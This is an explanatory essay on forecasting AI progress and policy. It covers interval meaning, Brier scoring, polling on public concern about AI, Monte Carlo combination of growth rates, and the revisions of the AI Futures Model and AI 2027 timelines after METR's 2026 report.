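Forecasters sometimes attach a range to a probability. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped. The central forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11–61%.

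The event will either happen or not, so the outcome, 0% or 100%, always lies outside such an interval, and so coverage can't be used to check the interval. The interval's meaning depends on how the organisers produced it, and there are two common possibilities.

An uncertainty range may describe disagreement between people. If most participants' answers lie between 11% and 61%, people with similar information reached very different conclusions, though each of them may be confident in a single number.

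A range may instead describe how far one person expects their forecast to move as new evidence arrives. The possible moves, weighted by their probabilities, should average out to zero. Suppose a forecaster at 34% is waiting for an election, and would go up to 61% after one result and down to 11% after the other. The forecaster must then give the first result a 46% chance, because 0.46 × 61% + 0.54 × 11% = 34%. If they thought it more likely than that, their forecast should already be higher than 34%.

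Two people who both give an event a 34% probability should accept the same bets on it today, even if one expects to revise that estimate substantially and the other doesn't. The difference matters to a ministry that can postpone a decision. Waiting helps if news next year is likely to move the probability to 61% or 11%, but not if the forecaster expects to stay near 34% until the outcome is known.

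### Why one outcome settles so little

The Brier score is the usual measure for probabilities of events. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score is proper, like the interval score.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that the EU will order a company to withdraw a model next year, and another gives 30%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.81 and 0.49 if the order comes, and 0.01 and 0.09 if it doesn't. If no order comes, that is only weak evidence for the 10% forecast, because events with a 30% chance fail to happen seven times in ten. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should then favour the 10% forecast by only 56% to 44%. An order would be stronger evidence, favouring the 30% forecast by 75% to 25%, but it wouldn't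 refute the 10% forecast, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

The next table extends this to five independent events, with the same two forecasts for each:

| Events that happen | Average score of 10% forecasts | Average score of 30% forecasts | Chance of this if 10% is right | Chance of this if 30% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 59% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 33% | 36% |
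| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1% | 13% |

If one of five possible events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance and one who gave each a 30% chance get equal scores, and the evidence hardly favours either. With 30 possible events, the first forecaster expects three to happen and the second expects nine. Choosing the first if five or fewer happen, and the second if six or more do, would identify the right one more than nine times in ten. But few organisers ever have 30 independent political events of one type, and a single policy change in Washington can decide several questions at once, as it did in June 2026.

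Forecasters can also easily get very low scores on political questions. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* stood at 1.5% for a restriction before the end of that month, and Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026* shows that the underlying question resolved as "no". The score is 0.0002, but anyone who assumed that governments do nothing in a few weeks would have done as well. In October 2025, 93 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a US restriction on foreign access to AI models at 1.9%. Their forecast looks equally good, although the US government imposed such a restriction less than six months after their deadline. Comparing forecasts made a year or more ahead with a simple rule such as "no change" is a better test of skill.

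### A slow case: an agreement between the United States and China

The Commerce Department blocked a model with one letter. A treaty takes longer because two governments must negotiate it and then comply with it, so forecasters may wait years for an outcome and have to rely on early signs until then.

Forecasting questions need to define "agreement" at least as carefully as "restriction". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A loosely written question would count that statement as an agreement. At the other extreme, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They regard verification as a key part because the parties don't trust each other. A series of questions,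 each stricter than the last, could cover a joint statement, a signed text devoted to AI, binding limits on training, and inspections to enforce them.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent by 2035, and 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. For protests against AI, 44% expected more coherence and 35% expected little effect. These percentages are the shares of respondents who expected each effect, not the probability of a treaty.

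For binding limits on training with inspections in force by the end of 2030, a probability of about 3% seems defensible. It rests on judgement, since no comparable agreement on AI exists from which to calculate a base rate. A signed text without limits is several times as likely. Some signs would justify raising the 3%:

- Both governments appoint technical delegations and meet on a fixed schedule.
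- They test a method of verification together, such as counting chips in data centres.
- Each passes a domestic law that lets it limit large training runs, without which it could not keep such a promise.
- An AI accident harms both countries, and neither blames the other.

Reasons to lower the estimate would include an armed confrontation, the end of regular talks or an accident that one side treats as an attack. New export controls are harder to interpret, because a government may also impose them to gain leverage in negotiations.

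How much a sign should change the forecast depends on how much more often it appears before an agreement than without one. If joint tests of verification are five times as likely when an agreement is coming as when it is not, observing them raises a 3% forecast to about 13%. A year without an agreement has much less effect, lowering the forecast from 3% to about 2.3% if the chance is spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030.

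## Public concern about AI

Governments have more reason to regulate AI if voters worry about it, so forecasts of public concern are useful for forecasting regulation. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* reproduces the rule for resolving the question, under which AI Digest would average the latest four monthly polls by Gallup, an American polling firm. Gallup lets people name problems in their own words and sorts the answers into categories, including "advancement of computers/technology". If Gallup added a category for AI, AI Digest would add the two shares, or use the larger one if the same people might be counted in both.

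The median forecast was only 1.4 percentage points too high, but it was 3.2 times the result, a larger relative error than for AI revenue. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. A few answered more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to draw attention to AI. They could have compared their answers with Gallup's figures for other issues. AI Digest notes that crime, education and race relations were each at 2% in April 2025.

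Other forecasters also overestimated the share. Six people answered Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2024). Their median was 1.4%, and the result fell below their 50% range of 0.8–3.3%. At one point, Manifold's traders gave an 18% chance to a share between 0.51% and 1%, and the same chance to a share above 5%.

### How few answers the result depends on

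Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by phone in July 2026, and 0.625% of them would be seven or eight people. Gallup weights the answers to match the population, so some people count more than others, which increases the sampling error. Gallup states a margin of error of ±4 percentage points for a share near 50%. A simple random sample would need only 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.04)² = 600 people for that margin, so the 1,200 interviews carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. The loss is similar in other polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68, which reduces its 1,330 respondents to an effective 790.

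With an effective sample of 600, a single poll showing 0.625% has a 95% interval of about 0.2–1.6%. The next table assumes that all eight polls behind the baseline and the result were as large as the one in July 2026:

| | September–December 2024 | September–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average that AI Digest used | 0.38% | 0.625% |
| Mentions among 4,800 people | 18 | 30 |
| 95% interval from sampling | 0.2–0.7% | 0.4–1.0% |

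The rise is 12 mentions. The standard error of the difference would be √(18 + 30) = 6.9 mentions in a simple random sample, but it is 9.8 after allowing for the weighting. If the true share had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance 22% of the time. Against the longer baseline of 0.45%, for March to December 2024, the figure is 34%. The polls therefore can't show whether concern rose during 2025. But the median forecast was too high, because a true share of 2% would have produced about 96 mentions.

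Rounding further weakens the comparison. Gallup publishes whole percentages, with an asterisk for shares below 0.5% and a dash if nobody named the problem. Gallup (2026) shows 1% for December 2025 and an asterisk for November. AI Digest seems to have counted each asterisk as 0.5%. If September and October also had asterisks, the four-month average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625%. Three asterisks and a dash average 0.375%, which rounds to the baseline of 0.38%.

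An asterisk can stand for much less than 0.5%. In July 2026, three of the 1,200 respondents, or 0.25%, were in the technology category after weighting. The true average for late 2025 could be between 0.13% and 0.75%, and the baseline between almost zero and 0.38%, so the share could have fallen.

### What averaging gains and costs

Averaging four equally large polls halves the sampling error, so a forecast is less likely to depend on one odd month. But detecting a change in a small share takes far more than four polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.375% to 0.625%, Gallup would need about 25,000 interviews before the rise and another 25,000 after it. At 1,200 interviews a month, all 50,000 would take about three and a half years.

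Averages are also slow to reflect sudden changes. If the share jumped from 0.5% to 4% in December, the four-month average would be only 1.4%, although the December poll alone would clearly show the jump. Organisers can avoid the rounding problem without this delay by resolving the question with Gallup's weighted counts, which Gallup publishes for at least some months. Choosing a question that a larger share of people answer in the same way helps more with sampling error.

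### Naming a problem and agreeing with one

Polls that mention AI produce much higher figures. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half were more concerned and 10% more excited, according to Aigazine's summary. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view in a late September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival.

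These figures are consistent with Gallup's. Gallup counts only people who name AI without prompting and consider it more important than inflation, immigration or bad government. A person who answers "inflation" can still tell Pew that AI is more worrying than exciting. Prompted questions also collect opinions from people who had hardly thought about AI and may agree partly because the pollster brought it up.

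The choice of polling firm does not explain the gap. In another of its surveys, Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good.

Even when polls ask unprompted questions, their results can differ by a factor of ten. In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026* asked people to name up to five issues that the government should work on, and 41% mentioned health care. In Gallup's poll that month, 4% named it as the most important problem. Gallup's respondents gave 1.4 answers each on average, so allowing five answers could explain a factor of about 3.5 at most. The rest probably comes from asking about priorities rather than the most important problem, and from how each organisation groups the answers. Grouping also matters for AI, since Gallup might classify "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment and a complaint about smartphones under technology.

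Small changes in the wording of a survey question can distort a trend. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, but Pew Research Center (2025) notes that the 2021 question was different. It described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Those harmless examples may have lowered concern, so dropping them could explain part of the 13-point rise.

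Polling methods differ as well. Gallup's interviewers phone randomly chosen numbers, AP-NORC uses a randomly recruited panel that answers online or by phone, and YouGov surveys volunteers online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects results from many such surveys, so readers can see how much they vary. But a reader who compares one firm's 2024 figure with another's 2026 figure could mistake a difference in method for a change of opinion.

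For its 2026 survey, AI Digest replaced the Gallup question with a prompted one from YouGov. The new measure is the percentage of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks minus the percentage who think the opposite. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gives the last value as −11 points. This difference will be easier to measure than a share below 1%, but in one poll of about 1,100 people it still has a margin of error of roughly seven points. The rules also accept a question about whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, so the result could depend on which wording YouGov uses last. A forecast of "public concern" can be checked only once someone has chosen the question, the polling firm and the date.

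### Concern in 2026

Several prompted survey series have moved towards concern. The table draws on Gallup's surveys, including *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026); YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026); and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

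| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad, workers) | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, adults under 30) | 36% | 47% in 2026 |
| AI's effects on society will be positive (YouGov) | 32% in August 2025 | 26% in January 2026 |
| The US needs more AI regulation (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |

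Two polls are enough to detect a six-point change. If the volunteers behave like a random sample, chance would produce a difference that large between the two YouGov polls only about one time in fifty. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

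The share of people who name AI unprompted as the most important problem has hardly moved. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows 1% in April 2026, asterisks from May to July, and 1% again in August and September. Gallup began its September interviews on September 1, so they may have missed much of the autumn's rise in concern. Before the November midterm elections, AI still ranked behind the economy, health care and the war with Iran, which led voters' priorities in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

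Forecasters still expect a large increase. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3% for January 2028. By July 2026, it had fallen to 11.7%, which is close to the 11% for "economy in general" in September. That looks too high for a central estimate, but a sudden rise is possible. Gallup's figure for war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, and a serious AI accident could raise concern about AI in a similar way. For January 2028, a median of about 2% and a 50% range of 1–5% seem defensible, with a long upper tail.

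### Votes on data centres and forecasts of regulation

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on measures to restrict data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 measures and that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026).

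The town votes are consistent with an earlier survey, cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. If opposition is that high nationally, opponents can still win in a town where it is 20 points lower. The towns were also not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised.

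The votes are poor evidence of concern about AI itself. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which would also be reasons to vote against a chemical plant. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's environmental impact in both parties, so concern about AI and these local concerns may overlap. The votes are still the best evidence available for forecasting local and state limits on data centres, because the motive matters less than the result for those forecasts. They should considerably raise the forecast probability of such limits, at least in places where residents can put a measure on the ballot. They provide little evidence about whether Congress will require approval before companies release a model.

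Polls showing support for AI regulation do little to reduce uncertainty about whether Congress will pass a law, because support would be high whether or not Congress was about to act. Suppose a forecaster gives a new federal statute a 10% chance, and thinks polls would show two-thirds support in 90% of cases where Congress passes one and 85% of cases where it doesn't. A poll showing that level of support should raise the forecast only to 10.5%. Polls are more useful for predicting what a law might contain. Labow finds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, while the parties differ more on environmental harm.

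A sustained rise in the share of Gallup respondents who name AI unprompted would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that AI was competing with the issues that decide elections. If a 5% share were three times as likely when a federal statute was coming as when one was not, seeing that share would raise the forecast from 10% to 25%. A single reading of 2% should have little effect, because even if the true share were only 1%, about one poll in seven would round to 2% or more by chance. Two such readings in a row would happen by chance only about one time in forty, so they would be a good reason to revise the forecast.

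## Many variables in one table or model

Chips, electricity, algorithms, revenue, laws and public concern influence one another, so people who want an overall picture of AI's future often collect many ranges in one table or combine them in a model. Readers can check each range in a table separately. A model turns the ranges into a single output, such as the date when AI could replace human programmers, and that output also depends on how the modeller links the inputs.

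### A table of 45 variables

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, publishes a collection of ranges called the *AI Risk Critical Uncertainties Model*. It gives each variable an estimate, a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and data that could resolve it. The stated count is 35 variables, but the tables list 45. According to the wiki, many of the values are rough guesses, and the model treats the variables as independent. The rows are therefore best read as claims to check.

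Anyone checking a row must first find out what it measures. For example, growth in chips of 60% a year could be right for the number of chips and far too low for their computing power. The next table gives a yardstick for four of the wiki's subjects and a quantity that is easy to confuse with each:

| Subject | Yardstick | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip growth | Computing power sold: 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and perhaps 1.3-fold if spending levels off | Number of chips sold, or the total stock |
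| Energy | AI servers' share of American electricity in 2030: 3–11% | Share of all data centres: 9.5–15.3% in one set of scenarios |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Frontier progress: 2.4- to 20-fold a year | Catch-up, which is faster |
| Public concern | Americans who name AI or technology unprompted in January 2028: 0.5–11% | Americans more concerned than excited: 50% in 2025 |

The last three yardsticks are the 50% ranges from the earlier sections, widened to 80% to match the wiki's percentiles. On a bell curve, an 80% range is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range. Applied to logarithms, this widens a 50% range of 4- to 12-fold to an 80% range of 2.4- to 20-fold. If a row has a much narrower range than a yardstick for the same quantity and date, its author needs evidence that the earlier sections lack. This check doesn't apply to rows in other units.

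The data listed beside a variable may only narrow its range, as utility sales do for AI's share of electricity.

If all 45 ranges were calibrated, about nine outcomes should fall outside them. If the variables were independent, the number of misses would typically differ from nine by about three. If the correlation between any two misses were only 0.1, the typical difference would be about six, so a reader who found 15 misses could not conclude that the ranges were too narrow.

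### Combining two growth rates

The same assumption of independence matters even more when a modeller multiplies variables. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The forecaster expects training compute to grow 3-fold a year, with a 50% range of 2 to 4.5 (invented for this example). For efficiency, the 50% range of 4 to 12 has a midpoint of 6.9 on a logarithmic scale.

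Both rates are log-normal, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that can't be negative and whose errors multiply. The standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.60 for compute and 0.81 for efficiency.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input at random, calculates the output and repeats this many times. Here each run has three steps:

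1. Draw two random numbers from a standard bell curve, for example 0.5 and −1.
2. Turn them into growth rates: 3 × e^(0.60 × 0.5) = 4.05 for compute, and 6.9 × e^(0.81 × −1) = 3.07 for efficiency.
3. Multiply the two, which gives 12.4-fold growth in effective compute.

After thousands of runs, the modeller sorts the results and reads off the percentiles. To give the inputs a correlation of 0.6, the modeller replaces the second random number with 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. In the example this changes −1 to −0.5, so efficiency grows 4.6-fold and effective compute 18.7-fold. The median output is 21-fold in every case, but the ranges differ:

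| Correlation | 50% range | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 13–32 | 8.9–48 |
| 0 | 10.5–41 | 5.7–76 |
| 0.6 | 8.8–49 | 4.1–106 |

The right row depends on where the uncertainty comes from. For forecasts of future growth, the correlation is probably positive, because investors who pay for more chips also pay for more research, and some new methods work only at large scale. For estimates of past growth, it is probably negative, because researchers who overestimate the growth in training compute underestimate the growth in efficiency.

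A common shortcut is to multiply the ends of the ranges, which gives 8 to 54. That would be a 50% range only if the two rates were perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the range contains the outcome about 65% of the time, and the excess over 50% grows with each added input.

Errors also accumulate over time. If both rates are unknown but constant, effective compute grows about 9,000-fold in three years, with an 80% range of about 180 to 440,000 if the inputs are independent and 70 to 1.2 million if their correlation is 0.6. If the rates instead varied independently from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the range with independent inputs would narrow to 950 to 85,000. A modeller who draws a new growth rate for every simulated year therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about the long-run rate.

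### Cotra's dates with other people's inputs

Hadshar also put the 2022 tournament superforecasters' answers on compute prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's 2020 model of when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Everything else stayed as Cotra had it:

| Inputs | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
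| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Their most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Their most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of the 90% interval around the group's median.

Spending and the price of compute explain most of the gap between these dates. At the start of the period, Cotra's inputs imply a training run about 155 times as large as the superforecasters' inputs do. After ten years of growth at each side's rates, it is about 3,200 times as large. The superforecasters' faster gains in efficiency offset only part of this difference in size.

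Large changes in a model's inputs can have little effect on its output. The tournament's experts gave answers about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did, but the two groups' medians produced similar dates. This happened because the model has a very wide distribution for how much compute transformative AI needs, a quantity none of the tournament's questions covered.

The superforecasters did not accept the model itself. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. Their direct answers are also inconsistent with each other. The tournament defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and the same people gave a 3% chance of such a year by 2100, which is lower than their answer for 2070.

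Later data have instead moved the dates earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra was close on spending and price, a more favorable result than a comparison with the $1 billion run forecast for 2025 gives. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%. Over five years, those rates give gains of 243-fold and 3.7-fold. A similar model by Tom Davidson originally predicted human-level general AI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), updating that model with newer data on compute and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

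### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a new model that December. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary as well. Nobody will observe which option a company would prefer, so deciding when either milestone has arrived will take judgement.

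The December version starts from METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete. It sets the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. As AI takes over more coding, software research speeds up, which raises effective compute and allows more automation. The supply of chips for experiments limits this feedback. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation with different values for each parameter.

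The model links how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, so these parameters are not independent. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in research taste alone make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in the group's previous model. The share rises to about 35% among simulations where coding is automated in 2027. A forecaster who assumed automation in 2027 but still used the 17% figure would underestimate the chance of this acceleration.

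Critics have focused on the structure. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which the physicist and blogger titotal wrote in June 2025, examined the earlier model. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes the central objection, that the model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against existing data. It replies that the forecasters never asked anyone to trust the model completely and used other evidence themselves. This is a fair defence of their final forecasts, but it doesn't answer the objection to the model.

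Past data also can't determine the shape of the curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the time-horizon data, and all four matched it equally well. The 95% interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with one shape and July 2028 to March 2032 with another. Each interval assumes its shape is right. In the AI Futures Model, switching from accelerating to steady exponential growth delayed Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

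### Four revisions in twelve months

The group changed its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026. New data explain only some of the movement:

| Revision | Main causes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Rebuilt model | Full automation of coding about five years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons; shorter required task length | Automated Coder 1.5 to 2 years earlier |
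| August 2026 | Two new methods, with weights chosen by each author | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

With Eli Lifland's parameters, December's five-year delay in the forecast had four sources. About two years came from assuming that early AI tools have less effect on research, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from modelling experiment compute, and one from slower projected growth in compute and staff. The remaining year came from revised parameters, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Only those 0.6 years clearly came from checking the old forecast against new data.

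The April revision used both data and judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that, after METR updated its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task that an Automated Coder must complete with 80% success from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second change was a judgement, since no dataset shows which task length is right.

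A simple extrapolation can separate the effects of the two changes. If the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and a year of work is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. The new doubling time and the new required task length together reduce this to about 42 months. The doubling time accounts for 16 to 18 months of the reduction and the task length for 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. Most of the April revision therefore followed from data, although this calculation assumes steady growth, which is simpler than the group's own model.

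In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, meaning that programmers work at twice the normal speed, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months from August 2026.

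| Assumption changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

The current speed-up matters most here, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The trend is also uncertain. Seven months before that survey, 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool reported a median of 1.25, so some of the increase may come from comparing different groups and different averages.

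All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considers somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, because one person chose the parameters for all three and the methods share the rest of the model. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simplified speed-up model before setting parameters. Their final dates for the Automated Coder also show how much judgement remains after people agree on a model:

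| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Some of these figures include corrections to the model's output. Halstead thought 70% by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. All three forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose, which the group had not stated clearly before August. If governments or companies do slow it, the forecasts can't be scored.

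### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

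The figure of two is based partly on scores on Anthropic's own capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

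METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting speed-up from AI at 1.7, which matches 2^0.8 = 1.74. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the result is 1.4. If we keep the 80% but replace the 2 with the 1.4 for all companies, the result is 1.3. The 1.7 therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement and on which models are compared.

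Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all now expect this milestone in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

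Filtering gives METR's estimate a great deal of weight. Suppose the model's median speed-up for November had been 1.2 and METR's informal range, converted to AI's share, is an 80% range of about 1.2 to 2.4. Weighting the model and METR by their precision then gives a combined estimate of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. It is reasonable to object that the surprise itself discredits the model, and the paper lists several ways the model may have been wrong. But in that case, the simulations that survive the filter also come from a doubtful model. The simpler extrapolations support a date in 2027 or 2028 better than the February 2027 figure does.

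Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but less far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will automate its own research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress, in which case part of November's movement would have been a late response to old evidence.

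### Grading AI 2027

The group also checks its scenario by estimating how fast events are moving compared with its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%. The August figure also reflects a change of method, since they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute.

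Dividing the time between a scenario's publication and a predicted event by the pace of progress gives an adjusted date for the event. *AI 2027* puts the Automated Coder 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.3 years, which gives a date of mid-2027. The 70–90% range gives dates from about March to October 2027, but it covers only different ways of averaging past results, not the chance that the pace will change.

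The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the predicted 85%. In August the largest error was in a survey measure of AI's public prominence. The speed-up of AI research was also well behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it started. Three months later, METR's report led them to place the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. This reversal shows how uncertain the measurement is, and the speed-up is the measure most closely tied to the milestones.

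Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, and Kokotajlo's own median for the rapid acceleration it depicts was already 2028 at publication. Progress was therefore likely to be slower than in the scenario, so a pace below 100% does not by itself mean that the authors were too optimistic. A calibration test would need the ranges behind each prediction, which a single scenario doesn't contain.

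### When narrowing a range is worth the cost

Titotal declined to propose a better model and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Whether to make such a plan or seek better forecasts depends on the value of information, which is how much having the information before deciding improves a decision-maker's expected result.

Suppose a power company must decide this year whether to spend $100 million on a new substation. It estimates a 40% chance that AI data centres will need the capacity. If they do and the substation is missing, the company loses $300 million. Not building has an expected cost of 0.4 × $300 million = $120 million, which is more than the cost of building, so the company builds. If it knew future demand, it would build only in the 40% of cases where the substation is needed, at an expected cost of $40 million. Perfect information is worth the difference,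 $100 million − $40 million = $60 million.

Real studies are less reliable. If a study is right 80% of the time whichever way demand turns out, and it predicts low demand, the chance of high demand falls from 40% to 14%. The company then cancels the substation. This is how the study earns its value:

| Information | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | – |
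| Study that is right 60% of the time | $96 million | $4 million |
| Study that is right 80% of the time | $68 million | $32 million |
| Perfect | $40 million | $60 million |

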